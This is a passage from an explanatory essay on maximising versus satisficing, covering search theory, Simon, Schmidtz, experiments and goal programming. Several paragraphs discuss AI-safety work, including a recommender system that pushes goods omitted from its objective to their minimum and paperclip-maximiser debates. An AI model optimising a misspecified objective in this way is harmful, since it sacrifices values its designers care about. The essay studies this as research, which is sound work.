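This gives 50 units of x when p is 1 and 26.7 when p is 1.5.

Finally, suppose the agent maximises 3·min(x, 60) + y, where min(x, 60) is the smaller of x and 60. Each of the first 60 units of x adds 3 to the total, and further units add nothing. Up to 60 units, a euro spent on x adds 3 at the old price and 2 at the new one, while a euro spent on y adds 1. The agent therefore buys 60 units of x at either price and spends the rest on y.

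The last column of the table doubles the budget and leaves x at its original price.

| What the agent maximises | (x, y) at €1 | (x, y) at €1.50 | (x, y) at €1 with €200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x + 4y | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | (200, 0) |
| √x + √y | (50, 50) | (26.7, 60) | (100, 100) |
| 3·min(x, 60) + y | (60, 40) | (60, 10) | (60, 140) |

Having two goals does not by itself make an agent settle for enough of each. The agent with the weighted sum buys only one good, and switches to the other when the price changes. The agent with diminishing returns buys some of both, but the amounts change with prices and budgets. Only the agent with a cap buys the same amount of x throughout.

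People who design AI systems have encountered the weighted-sum problem in practice. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) warns that when designers add several weighted terms together, one tends to dominate. *Harmony Harness* (2026), on improving the software around AI agents for both usefulness and security, argues that optimizing a weighted sum sacrifices security whenever usefulness is easier to gain.

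### What makes an amount stay enough

The agent reaches the cap only if the price of x is low enough. If x cost €2, the agent would spend all its money on 50 units, and above €3 it would buy none. A satisficer in Simon's sense that required 60 units would find both results unsatisfactory. The agent with the cap considers x worth buying up to 60 units at any price below €3, but has no minimum it must reach.

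The value of x also has to drop suddenly. Living things often want something only up to a certain level, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a model of this called homeostatic regulation. In the model, an animal tries to reduce the gap between its internal state and a set point, for example by eating when it is hungry.

Suppose the set point is 60 units of x and the agent's loss is a tenth of the squared gap, so that it maximises y − (x − 60)²/10. The last units before 60 then add very little, so the agent buys only 55 units at €1 and 52.5 at €1.50. If the loss is instead three times the gap, it buys exactly 60 at both prices. The pensioner's pleasures also fade gradually, so with only ten free hours she stops reading well before she has read as much as she would like.

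An agent can settle on a fixed amount of x without losing all interest in more. If each unit beyond the 60th still added half a unit of value, the agent would buy 60 at either price, and more only if the price fell below 50 cents. "Only satiation gives a fixed amount" is therefore a good rule of thumb if satiation means a sharp drop in value at a particular point.

Someone who builds such a threshold into an objective needs to know roughly what range the options cover. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), on AI agents for automated laboratories, describes a search among 48 ligands, molecules that bind to metals. The system penalized a ligand's bulk only above 350 cubic ångströms. Only one of the 48 exceeded that, so the objective had almost no effect on the search, though somebody had presumably thought it important.

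### When the best plan stops short

Diminishing returns don't guarantee a compromise. With square roots, a compromise looks inevitable because the first units of each good are immensely valuable. Suppose instead that the agent can afford 100 units in total, at equal prices. The value of another unit of x falls steadily from 3 to 2 over those 100 units, while the first unit of y is worth only 1.5. The agent should then spend everything on x. It should divide its money only if the first unit of y is worth more than the hundredth unit of x.

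Diminishing value can also be too weak to offset increasing returns in production. Take the crude model of greedy work, in which h hours yield h²/100 units, and let the agent maximise √x + √y. Since √(h²/100) is h/10, the total is

h/10 + (100 − h)/10 = 10

for every division of the hours. The two effects cancel exactly, and the agent has no reason to prefer an even split to a life spent on one goal. If its value diminished more slowly than a square root, it should specialise. If it diminished faster, it should split its time. The second premise should therefore say that returns diminish overall, from the hour spent to the value received, and not merely that they diminish somewhere along the way.

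The resemblance to satisficing is also only partial. When x costs €1 per unit, an agent that maximises √x + √y buys the same amounts as one that insists on 50 units of x. If the price of x rises, only the maximiser cuts back on it at first, just as weights and minimum requirements in the hours example lead to different choices when circumstances change. The satisficer might eventually cut back too by lowering its aspiration level, so an observer would have to compare their purchases before that level had time to adjust.

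### Conflicting goals and diminishing returns

In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jobst Heitzig proposes designing AI systems that do not maximise anything. A commenter replied that designers could keep the maximiser and give it conflicting goals with diminishing returns, and that neither feature would be enough alone. Without diminishing returns, an agent with conflicting goals works out which one is the most valuable and ignores the others. If the goals have diminishing returns but do not conflict, the agent can always gain a little more by pushing further. With both features, the goals reach a self-adjusting balance that, in the commenter's words, "looks like satisficing".

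The three purchases mostly support this. The agent that maximises 5x + 4y has conflicting goals but no diminishing returns, and it buys only one good. An agent that cared only about √x would have diminishing returns but no second goal, so it would spend its last euro on x however little that added. The agent that maximises √x + √y has both conflicting goals and diminishing returns, and it divides its money between the two goods.

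There are two exceptions. Conflicting goals alone lead an agent to settle for enough of each if returns diminish in production, as they do in the hours example. A cap on how much of something the agent values has the same effect without any conflict. An agent that cares only about min(x, 60) has no reason to buy a 61st unit, even with €40 left over.

The commenter added that every goal must have diminishing returns, which is a serious restriction. Suppose an agent has €100 and maximises x + √y, when each good costs €1 a unit. It buys 99.75 units of x and 0.25 units of y. With €1,000, it would still buy 0.25 units of y. There must also be no "win-win" option that removes the conflict. If a shop sold a unit of x and a unit of y together for €1, the agent would spend its €100 on these pairs and get 100 units of each.

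Heitzig had a different worry, that designers may leave out a goal altogether. He pointed to an example in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), where the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. A system that counted all four would aim for 5 units of each, a total of 20, although it could have had 10 units of any one alone.

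The designer, however, includes only revenue and engagement in the system's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a system settles down at all, every good left out of its objective ends at its minimum. If that minimum is zero, the system ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement, a total of 14.1. The total may rise first. Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 of each omitted good, a total of 18. On its way to 14.1, it could pass through 5 units of every good, a total of 20.

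Heitzig's remedy is to give the system a modest target for the goods it knows about. In this example, a system that changed things gradually along this path and stopped when revenue and engagement added up to 10 would leave the designer with the full 20. Any target up to about 13 would leave the designer better off than at the start. The gradual path matters because a system that could jump straight to any satisfactory outcome might choose 5 units of revenue, 5 of engagement and none of the rest, which also meets the target of 10.

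*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same model, finds that listing all the goals is not a complete remedy, because under some conditions an agent that cares about everything people care about can still produce a catastrophe.

### Limiting the parts for the sake of the whole

Most people have no formula for what they value, but Schmidtz gives a version of the argument that doesn't require one. He points out that some goals are part of others. Someone might want better clothes to improve their appearance, a better appearance to get a promotion, and the promotion to advance their career. He calls the best result for one aspect of life a local optimum and the best result for life as a whole a global optimum.

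A person who sought the best possible wardrobe without limit would soon damage the career the clothes were meant to help. Someone who wants life as a whole to go well therefore limits what they put into each narrower aim, and often has to invent those limits. A house-hunter, for example, could knock on every door in town, but she chooses to look only at houses with a "for sale" sign, in certain neighbourhoods and below a certain price.

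Schmidtz distinguishes two ways of limiting a search. Someone looking for a house can limit what she puts into the search, for example by looking for only a month, or she can set an aspiration level and accept the first house that meets it. If she finds such a house on the first day, the second approach lets her spend the remaining weeks on goals she has not yet met.

The hours example roughly shows how the two limits compare. Let x be the quality of the house and y everything else she could achieve in 100 hours, and suppose she wants the highest x + y. If she expects h hours of searching to yield 10√h units of quality, she should search for 50 hours and expect a house of quality 70.7. She can set either a limit of 50 hours or an aspiration level of 70.7, and the result is the same if the market is as she expects. The table gives her total, x + y, when the market turns out twice as good or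 half as good.

| Market | 50-hour limit | Aspiration level of 70.7 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 141 | 141 | 141 |
| Twice as good | 212 | 164 | 224 |
| Half as good | 106 | 50 | 112 |

A house-hunter with a rigid aspiration level does badly in both markets. In the good market, she stops after 12.5 hours, when she should have gone on for 80. In the bad one, she uses all 100 hours without finding a satisfactory house and has no time left for anything else.

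Schmidtz expects people to avoid both mistakes by changing their plans. Someone who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes, in a neighbourhood they don't know, may decide they were too pessimistic and raise their level, or spend another day or two looking. Someone who has had two terrible weeks may gladly accept a house that meets a much lower level, although half the month remains. People can also set both a satisfactory level and a time limit, and stop at whichever they reach first.

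The aspiration level does better if any house value above 70.7 is of no use to her. Then, in the good market, she gets the best possible total, 164, by stopping after 12.5 hours, and only 141 by searching for all 50. So the case for a fixed level again depends on satiation.

Schmidtz describes some conditions that make satisficing sensible. It suits concrete goals, because a person who knows exactly what they want can stop when they find it. A person with only a vague idea usually does better to set a time limit and take what they like best. Someone who knows a lot about the options has more reason to look for the best one, because they can identify it more easily.

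He thinks the size of the stakes is crucial. Hardly anyone cares about the difference between satisfactory toothpaste and the best toothpaste. A shopper could try to calculate exactly when to stop searching, but the information needed for that isn't worth collecting for toothpaste either.

Some goals also bring rewards only after the search ends. Moving house is expensive, and a person who moved every month would keep paying to move without ever getting to enjoy the house. Schmidtz makes a similar point about jobs and marriages, whose rewards depend partly on a commitment to stop looking for something better. This reason for settling applies even without diminishing returns, when the tenth month of searching would turn up as much as the first.

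### Whether this is only maximising under another name

Many people would reply that none of this is an alternative to maximising. In *Two Views of Satisficing*, Slote (2009) describes a widely held view that seeking less than the best makes sense only in cases such as when maximising is impossible or when settling for less in one place leads to the best overall result. Four contributors to *Satisficing and Maximizing*, including Schmidtz, hold that satisficing is rational only as a means to a global optimum. *We Are Optimizers* concludes that people who satisfice for this reason are optimisers.

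The objection is correct for an agent that combines its goals in a formula. The agent that maximises √x + √y is a motivated submaximiser in Tucker's sense, like the agent that chose (80, 60) in the hours example. Its second goal gives it a reason to take less x, but no reason to want only a certain amount of x for its own sake. The argument from several goals therefore does not support radical satisficing.

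Tucker also considers a person who finds that they do best overall by habitually aiming for enough, and who comes to value having enough for its own sake. He doesn't count this as satisficing, because the habit still serves a further aim of getting as much as possible. By Simon's broader definition, though, this person is a satisficer in daily life, whatever led them to form the habit.

The objection is weaker against the house-hunter. Schmidtz agrees that her limits should serve her life as a whole, but denies that her rule is really a maximising rule. She stops because the house is satisfactory, without calculating that further searching wouldn't be worthwhile. Someone who did calculate this might stop at the same house, but would need different information, such as the chance of finding a better one. If we call them both maximisers, we credit the house-hunter with a calculation she never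 made and perhaps couldn't have made.

Heitzig regards it as trivially true that the agent behaves as if she were maximising something. For any program that gives a definite output for each input, we can define a function that equals 1 for the output the program gives and 0 for every other. The program's output always maximises this function, but we can construct the function only after running the program, so it doesn't explain how the program chose. By contrast, the hypothesis that the agent maximises √x + √y can be tested. Anyone who proposes it before the price rises has to predict that she will cut back to 26.7 units of x, and may be wrong.

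The objection also assumes that a best overall result exists. Schmidtz borrows a counterexample from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that waiting another day is always better. There is no best day to drink it, but never drinking it would be a waste. The immortal can sensibly decide to drink it by the end of the year and settle on New Year's Eve, although New Year's Day would have been better.

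Ordinary lives can lack a best plan too. Schmidtz imagines having to choose between fighting for a cause he deeply believes in and staying with a family that needs him. Like Sen's Ashraf, he may have no way to rank the two. He can then maximise only in the weak sense of not choosing a dominated option.

A maximiser might advise against acquiring goals that can conflict so badly. Schmidtz replies that people get the full benefit of their families and ideals only if they value them for their own sake, and that things valued like this tend to be hard to compare. He would rather have some regrets about what he gave up than have no goals that could cause them.

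## Cost-sensitive maximisers and satisficers compared

Schmidtz's house-hunter stops at the first satisfactory house without calculating whether she should look further. A cost-sensitive maximiser does calculate this. It maximises benefit minus cost, counting the time and effort of searching as costs, so it too usually stops before seeing every house in town. In the simplest kind of search, both agents follow the rule of accepting the first offer above a certain level.

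### The reservation level

Suppose an agent wants one good offer, and offers arrive one at a time. Each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and each costs c to obtain, in the same units. If the best offer so far is worth r, the agent can work out whether to pay for another:

1. The chance that the next offer is better is (100 − r)/100.
2. A better offer is equally likely to be anywhere between r and 100, so on average it improves on r by (100 − r)/2.
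3. Multiplying these gives the expected gain from one more offer, (100 − r)²/200.
4. The agent should go on if this gain is more than c, and stop if it is less.

It is indifferent when

(100 − r)²/200 = c, which gives r = 100 − √(200c)

This value of r is the agent's reservation level. The agent only needs to look one offer ahead to find it. If another offer isn't worth c now, it won't be worth c later, because the best offer so far never gets worse. An agent that can't return to offers it has refused has the same reservation level, because its prospects after each refusal are the same as before.

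| Cost of an offer | Reservation level | Offers needed, on average | Average value accepted | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 8 | 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 60 |

The expected result after costs always equals the reservation level. When offers cost 2, an agent that keeps searching can expect to end up with 80, so it gives up 80 by accepting an offer. The reservation level is therefore an opportunity cost. If offers cost more than 50, the agent shouldn't search at all, because the first offer is worth only 50 on average.

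A satisficer that accepts the first offer above a fixed aspiration level a, somewhere between 0 and 100, behaves exactly like a maximiser with a search cost of (100 − a)²/200 per offer. The cost is 4.5 for a level of 70 and 0.125 for a level of 95. Someone who watched either agent search a thousand times under the same conditions, without knowing its search cost, could not tell which kind it was. The match fails only for levels that no offer can reach. A satisficer with a level of 110 would search for ever, which would not be sensible for a maximiser with any positive search cost.

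### Simon's house seller

Simon derived a similar result in the appendix to his 1955 paper. His house seller pays nothing for offers but has to wait for them. Each day she sets an acceptance price and takes the day's highest offer if it is above that price. Otherwise she keeps the house and tries again the next day. If she knows how likely every offer is on every future day, she can maximise the expected sale price by setting each day's acceptance price equal to the price she can expect if she doesn't sell that day and sets her later acceptance prices in the same way.

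The best acceptance price equals the value of waiting. Elsewhere in the paper, Simon writes that economists would place the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory prices where the seller is indifferent between selling and not selling, and he calls this "an opportunity cost concept".

Something has to stop the seller from waiting for ever. Simon mentions falling prices and the discounting of later sales, but he settles on a last day, when she will sell for certain. She can then work backwards to find the lowest price she should accept on each earlier day. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 thousand dollars. On the last day she takes any offer, and the average offer is 50, so on the day before she should accept anything above 50. Half of that day's offers are above 50, and these average 75, so if she still has the house that morning, she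 can expect (75 + 50)/2 = 62.5. Her acceptance price two days before the end is therefore 62.5. The same calculation gives 69.5 three days before the end and 74.2 four days before.

Once the seller has an acceptance price, she only has to compare it with the offers she gets. But to find that price, she needs what Simon describes as virtually complete information about the offers on all later days. He thought a seller without this information would manage in a more "bumbling" way. She would assume some price at which she could certainly sell in the end, start with a high acceptance price, and adjust it as she saw what people were offering, without calculating any probabilities.

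### How a new goal lowers the level

The cost of an offer is often mostly time that could be spent on other goals. Suppose a job seeker scores jobs from 0 to 100, takes an hour to find each one, and values an hour spent on her other goals at 2 points. Her reservation level is then 80. If she has a child and an hour at home is now worth 8 points, her reservation level falls to 60. Her average search time falls from 5 hours to 2.5, and the average score of the job she takes falls from 90 to 80.

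She cares as much about her job as before, and the jobs on offer haven't changed, but she accepts less because the new goal has made her time more valuable. This is perhaps the clearest formal link between having several objectives and settling for enough of each, and it applies to an agent that maximises throughout. A new goal has this effect only if it is a better use of an hour than her existing goals. If an hour spent on it were worth only 1 point, she would keep her old level.

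With diminishing returns, the opportunity cost also rises during the search, so the agent lowers its standards even though later offers are as good as earlier ones. In the hours example, suppose each offer takes one of the agent's 100 hours, the agent can go back to earlier offers, and the hours left over go to a second objective. The first hour of searching reduces the second objective by about 0.5 units, so the agent starts with a reservation level of 90. With 25 hours left, another hour reduces it by about 1 unit, and the reservation level is 86. With four hours left, the reduction is 2.7 units and the level is 77.

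A second goal can also raise the acceptance level, if the same search serves both goals. In *Multiple Buying or Selling with Vector Offers*, Bruss and Ferguson consider someone with several houses to sell, who pays a single cost for each round of offers until she has sold them all. Suppose she has two houses, each round costs 2, and each house receives an independent offer between 0 and 100. With one house left, she should accept anything above 80, as before. With both unsold, each round brings two offers for the same cost, so she should be choosier. If only one offer is above 80, she should accept it only if it is above about 86.5.

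### Tests that separate the two agents

A maximiser and a satisficer can behave identically under constant conditions, so an observer has to change the conditions to tell them apart. The table compares a maximiser whose offers cost 2 with a satisficer whose aspiration level stays at 80.

| What changes | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| Offers cost 8 instead of 2 | Accepts anything above 60 | Still insists on 80 |
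| Offers range from 50 to 150 | Insists on 130 | Still accepts anything above 80 |
| Offers range from 0 to 75 | Accepts anything above about 58 | Finds nothing acceptable |
| Offers of 85 and 95 arrive together | Takes 95 | May take either, or takes 95 |
| After accepting 85, it can swap to 95 for nothing | Swaps | May refuse, or swaps |

A satisficer that keeps a fixed acceptance level can do worse than the maximiser when conditions change. If each offer costs 8 to examine, the satisficer still examines five on average and ends up with 50 after costs, compared with 60 for the maximiser. If offers instead range from 50 to 150, the satisficer gets about 112 and the maximiser 130.

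Simon's satisficer doesn't keep a fixed level, however. Suppose it adjusts its level until about one offer in five is acceptable. If the range of offers moves up to 50–150, its level rises to 130, the same as the maximiser's. If the range shrinks to 0–75, its level falls to 60, close to the maximiser's 58. But if offers cost 8 instead of 2, one in five is still above 80, so its level stays at 80. A change in search cost therefore distinguishes the two agents better than a change in the offers, unless the satisficer also counts a costly search as a difficult one.

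The answers in the last two rows depend on whether the satisficer is ordinary, is radical or follows only Simon's two steps. The same ambiguity arose in a discussion of Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. One participant imagined a machine with a target of 9 expected paperclips that could choose either 20 for certain or a 90 percent chance of an astronomically large number. He assumed it would take the 20. Another pointed out that both options exceed 9 in expectation, so the machine could just as easily gamble, and that its designers would have to add a rule for breaking ties.

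In another example from the discussion, Sally, a satisficer who wants 9 paperclips, is on a game show. The host offers her 9, and she knows that if she refuses, he will offer her 10. Sally takes the 9 because they are enough, whereas a maximiser would refuse them and wait for the 10. This seems a better test than two simultaneous offers, but it isn't decisive either, since a satisficer that picks the best option it knows of might count the 10 as one of its options and wait too.

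### Whether satisficing is just maximising with costs

Some people define satisficers in a way that removes the difference. Another commenter on Armstrong's post said that in AI, a satisficer is an agent that optimises while counting all the costs, including gathering information and doing the calculations. If p is the number of paperclips and c is the cost of the optimisation, a maximiser might maximise p, while a satisficer would maximise p − c. It would stop when further effort would cost more than it gained. Someone replied, correctly, that satisficers would then be a kind of maximiser, since an agent that maximises p − c is a cost-sensitive maximiser. Armstrong was using "satisficer" to mean an agent that is content with a certain level of expected utility, and he eventually concluded that this part of the argument was about language.

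A better reason for the reduction is that every attainable level is optimal for some search cost. An economist can therefore always find a cost that explains where a satisficer stops, which seems to make a second kind of agent unnecessary. But the explanation holds only if the same cost still works when conditions change. A satisficer that insists on 80 whatever offers cost behaves as if they always cost 2, so the explanation is wrong if they actually cost 8.

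Schmidtz thinks that the two agents stop for different reasons. On this account, the maximiser multiplies the chance of finding a better option by the value of finding it, subtracts the cost of further search, and stops if the result is below zero. Suppose it has an offer of 85 and each new offer costs 2. If the chance of a better offer is 0.15 and the average improvement is 7.5, further search is worth 0.15 × 7.5 − 2, or about −0.9, so the maximiser stops. The satisficer stops because 85 is above its threshold of 80, which it can tell without knowing the chance of a better offer, the average improvement or the cost of searching.

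Schmidtz uses the example of a cafeteria. A satisficer walks along the counter and takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser continues to the end of the counter, or until time runs out, and takes the best meal it has seen. They may end up with the same lunch. But he notes that even the best meal may not be satisfactory, in which case the optimiser eats it anyway, while the satisficer has to lower its standards or go hungry.

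The agents' different reasons lead to different behaviour. If someone tells both agents that offers now cost 8, the maximiser includes that fact in its calculation and the satisficer doesn't. The separating tests work because each one changes something that only one of the agents takes into account.

Simon objected that people usually don't have the information a maximiser needs. *Evaluating Search Cost Models* (Düll, Karle and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classic search models assume consumers know the true distribution of prices. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) discussed the economist George Stigler's influential 1961 theory of search, in which a used-car buyer searches until the cost of looking further equals the expected return. Simon said that he had shown the same rule with his house seller, but that a theory of search doesn't need it because an agent can use an aspiration level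 instead.

The lecture also describes how Simon first came to doubt that people balance costs at the margin. In the mid-1930s he studied playgrounds in Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the programme's aims but constantly argued over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising the children's play. According to Simon's economics textbooks, they should have compared what another dollar would achieve in each use. They didn't, and Simon concluded that they couldn't, because nobody could measure those achievements and the two men had incompatible ideas of what a playground was for. One saw it as a patch of green in a crowded city, and the other as a place for children to play together with adult help.

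If Simon was right, the two officials' problem was that they couldn't put a number on c. The opportunity cost of a dollar spent on maintenance is whatever it would have achieved in supervision, and they didn't know how much that was. For an agent with several objectives, this is a more serious problem than not knowing the distribution of offers. It can learn the distribution by looking at more offers, but it can't learn that way what an hour with its family is worth in points of salary.

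### The cost of deciding when to stop

Even an agent that could find out everything it needed would have to spend time doing so, and in cases like Schmidtz's toothpaste the information isn't worth the time. A shopper could work out how long to spend collecting it, but that calculation also takes time, as does deciding how long to spend on the calculation, and so on without end. The commenter who defined satisficing as maximising p − c included the cost of the calculations in c, so a p − c maximiser faces this regress. It can't fully account for a calculation's cost without some idea of that cost before it starts.

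Schmidtz considers the reply that the shopper needs only a rough stopping point. He answers that this is his point. If she accepts a rough answer because it is close enough, she is satisficing about when to stop, even if she isn't satisficing about toothpaste.

The reply is stronger than this suggests, because a rough answer loses very little. With offers between 0 and 100 that cost 2 each, an agent with the ideal level of 80 gets 80 after costs. A level of 75 gives it 79.5, 85 gives it 79.2, and even 70 gives it 78.3. An agent that has set its level between 70 and 85 can therefore gain at most 1.7 from thinking further about where to set it, and presumably even less from thinking about how long to think. A maximiser can stop there because it expects more thought to cost more than it would gain. That expectation is a guess about costs and benefits, which Schmidtz's satisficer doesn't make.

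The agent loses more by aiming too high than by aiming too low. It still gets 76.8 if it sets its level 15 points too low, at 65, but only 57.5 if it sets it 15 points too high, at 95, because it then goes through twenty offers on average and loses points for each. A maximiser that doesn't know the right level should therefore lean towards a modest one, which makes it look even more like someone who is easily satisfied.

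The agent may also be able to learn a good level instead of calculating it, by searching many times and adjusting the level after every offer. If an offer is above the level, the agent raises the level by a tenth of the difference. After every offer, high or low, it then lowers the level by a tenth of the offer's cost. When offers cost 2, each one lowers the level by 0.2. At a level of 80, one offer in five is higher, by 10 on average, and raises the level by an average of 1. This averages 0.2 per offer, which balances the reductions, so the level settles around 80. If the cost rises to 8, the level drifts down to around 60, and if offers improve by 50 points, it drifts up to around 130.

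In the long run, this agent passes the tests for a maximiser without calculating a probability. Simon similarly said in his Nobel lecture that choosing with aspiration levels that adapt might in the long run be equivalent to optimal choice, taking search costs into account. He cared most that people could actually choose this way. The agent must still know what an offer costs, so the rule would not have helped the two officials in Milwaukee.

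A further reply is that satisficers face the regress too. A satisficer needs an aspiration level, and if it tries to calculate the best one, it faces the maximiser's problem again. If it relies instead on habit, a guess or adjustment through experience, a maximiser can do the same. So the regress is a problem for any agent that insists on justifying every step by calculation, whichever rule it follows. It shows that any real maximiser leaves some decisions uncalculated, not that maximising is impossible.

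Simon said that companies using mathematics can satisfice either by finding the best solution for a simplified world or by finding a good enough solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. He and three colleagues had used the first approach to help a company that wanted to keep production and employment steady while demand went up and down. The exact problem was far too hard to solve, so they assumed that all the costs followed a simple quadratic formula, which gave an optimal rule that was easy to calculate. The rule was optimal only in the simplified world, and satisfactory at best in the real one. Similarly, if a job seeker calculates a reservation level of 80 by assuming that all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, that level is optimal only in the simplified world where the assumption holds, and satisfactory at best in the real one.

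### Experiments on when people stop

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested Simon's model on students at New York University. In each round, a student chose from a list of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions, so the students had to work it out to know what it was worth. Most amounts were small, averaging about $4 with a maximum of $35, and the instructions showed how likely each amount was. In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit, and each was paid the amounts they had picked in two rounds drawn at random.

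Researchers can learn little about how people search from final choices alone, because someone who misses the best option may have stopped early or looked in an unlucky order. Caplin and colleagues therefore ran another version with 76 students that counted whichever option the student had selected at a random moment within two minutes. Students didn't know when that moment would be, so it was in their interest to always keep the best option they had found so far selected. The record of their selections showed which option they had when they kept looking and which they had when they stopped.

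Most of the students searched one option at a time and stopped once they had found a high enough amount. A fixed threshold for each kind of list correctly described about 86 percent of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and 78 percent when they were long, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The students didn't seem to be setting themselves a time limit, since those who found a good amount early stopped quickly and those who kept switching took much longer. Caplin and colleagues also considered whether the students had read every option but made arithmetic mistakes. Mistakes large enough to explain the final choices would often have led students to switch to a worse option, which they rarely did.

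These results fit a satisficer, but they also fit a maximiser under constant conditions. Comparing lists is more informative. The table gives the figures for the basic version. The last column applies the reservation formula to the amounts in the experiment. It shows the cost of working out one sum at which the estimated level would be optimal for a student who cared only about money and effort.

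| Options | Operations in each sum | Missed the best option | Estimated level | Cost per sum that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $10.05 | $0.32 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $11.73 | $0.21 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $16.38 | $0.06 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $8.41 | $0.48 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $8.39 | $0.49 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $10.39 | $0.29 |

Students set a lower reservation level when the sums were longer, as a cost-sensitive maximiser would, because each option took more effort to check. But they also tended to set a higher level when the list was longer, which a maximiser would not do. A maximiser's reservation level depends on the effort of checking the next option and on what that option might be worth, and neither depends on the length of the list. Treating these students as maximisers would mean assuming that the effort of checking a short sum is equivalent to 32 cents in a list of ten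 and 6 cents in a list of forty.

Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb from everyday life, where people don't know in advance what is available and have more to learn from a longer list. The students may also have been aiming for something close to the best option in the list. The best of ten such amounts averages about $12 and the best of forty about $17, and the levels for short sums rise roughly in line with these averages.

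The version with the random moment provides another test. As time passes, the moment is more likely to have gone by, making further searching useless, so a maximiser would gradually lower its level. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that students did this. They thought the students might be satisficing for the reason Simon gave, using a rule that works fairly well in many situations instead of fitting it to each one.

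Other experiments have found that levels do fall during a search. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) gave 41 hungry students three seconds to choose among 4, 9 or 16 snacks, and tracked their eyes. The students were good at picking the best snack they had looked at. The model that best fitted their searches was a mixture, in which the chance of stopping rises with both the value of the best snack so far and the time already spent. It fitted better than models in which the students stopped at a fixed level of quality or looked at as many snacks as they could. This counts against a satisficer with a fixed level. It is weaker evidence about a cost-sensitive maximiser, because the optimal searcher in the comparison had no search costs.

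In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, by Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), students searched for wages under constant conditions, so the minimum acceptable wage that would earn them the most was also constant. The minimum they actually accepted fell sharply over time. Brown and colleagues considered two explanations, that the students were reacting to the costs they had already run up, and that time spent searching felt more or less costly as the search went on. Their evidence supported the second. If that explanation is right, the students were less irrational than they looked, because they lowered their standards as their time became more costly, like the agent in the hours example, even though the experimenters held all monetary costs constant.

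Neugebauer, Di Cagno and colleagues (2014), in *Recall Searching with and without Recall*, compared fixed and random search costs and found that participants moved towards the optimal reservation rule under both as they gained experience. Marcu and Noussair (2022), in *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option*, let some searchers pay to hold a price while they looked for a better one. When the cost of holding a price and the length of the search varied, behaviour changed broadly as a model of optimal search predicts. The model didn't become more accurate when it included regret, risk aversion or a failure to ignore past costs.

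The results of these two experiments fit the maximiser better than Caplin and colleagues' do, perhaps because the experimenters set the costs themselves. The students working through sums had to judge for themselves what their effort was worth. People may come close to maximising when they can see what a search costs, and fall back on a rule of thumb when the cost is their own time and effort.

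## Aspiration levels as a way to optimise several objectives

A rule of thumb saves people a calculation. An organisation that plans with a computer has less need of one, because the computer can search a huge number of plans. But its managers, like the two officials in Milwaukee, may still be unable to say what one objective is worth in terms of another. Researchers in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan such decisions, therefore combined Simon's aspiration levels with optimisation. The manager says how much of each objective would be enough, and the computer looks for the option that does best by that standard.

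### Goal programming

The oldest method of this kind is goal programming, which *Solving Inverse Problems for Steady-State Equations using A Multiple Criteria Model* (2019) traces to a 1955 paper by Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson. Jones and Tamiz (2010), in *Detection and Restoration of Pareto Inefficiency*, describe Simon's satisficing as its main philosophy. The manager sets a target for each objective, and the computer then takes three steps:

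1. It measures how far each option falls short of each target or exceeds it.
2. It multiplies every shortfall and every surplus by a weight, which may be zero but not negative.
3. It adds up the results and picks the option with the lowest total.

In the hours example, the computer gives sensible answers for two different pairs of targets. Targets of (80, 80) are out of reach, so with equal weights it picks (70.7, 70.7), which is 9.3 units short on each objective. Targets of (60, 80) are just attainable, and it meets them exactly.

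This method can leave resources unused when the targets are easy to reach. An agent can reach targets of (60, 70) with 36 hours on the first objective and 49 on the second. All the deviations are then zero, and since the total can't be lower, the computer stops there and leaves 15 hours unused. The agent could have used those hours to reach (65, 75). If surpluses have a positive weight, the computer even ranks (65, 75) below (60, 70), because it is 5 units above each target. If surpluses have a weight of zero, the two options tie, and the computer may return either. *The Efficacy of Utility Functions for Multicriteria Hospital Case-Mix Planning* (2023) points out the same weakness in planning how many patients of each type a hospital should treat. If the hospital can achieve its goals, the method gives it no incentive to do better.

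The flaw can appear even when one of the targets is too ambitious. Ogryczak (1994), in *A Goal Programming model of the reference point method*, tried eight pairs of targets on a small invented problem with two costs to minimise. Two standard versions of goal programming each returned a dominated option for three of the pairs. When he allowed only whole numbers, one version did so for four pairs and the other for six. With targets of (1, 8), the first target was out of reach because that cost could not go below 2. One version returned (2, 8) when (2, 6) was available, because it gave no credit for reducing the second cost below its target of 8.

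A manager could avoid this by setting only targets that are well out of reach, as the operations researcher Milan Zeleny proposed in the 1970s. Every deviation is then a shortfall, and reducing it always helps. But Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, objects that goal programming appeals to people because they can set a goal and try to come close to it, and that it loses this appeal if they may set only unrealistic goals. *A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019) describes another fix: check whether the result is dominated and, if it is, then look for an undominated option.

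### The boss and the staff

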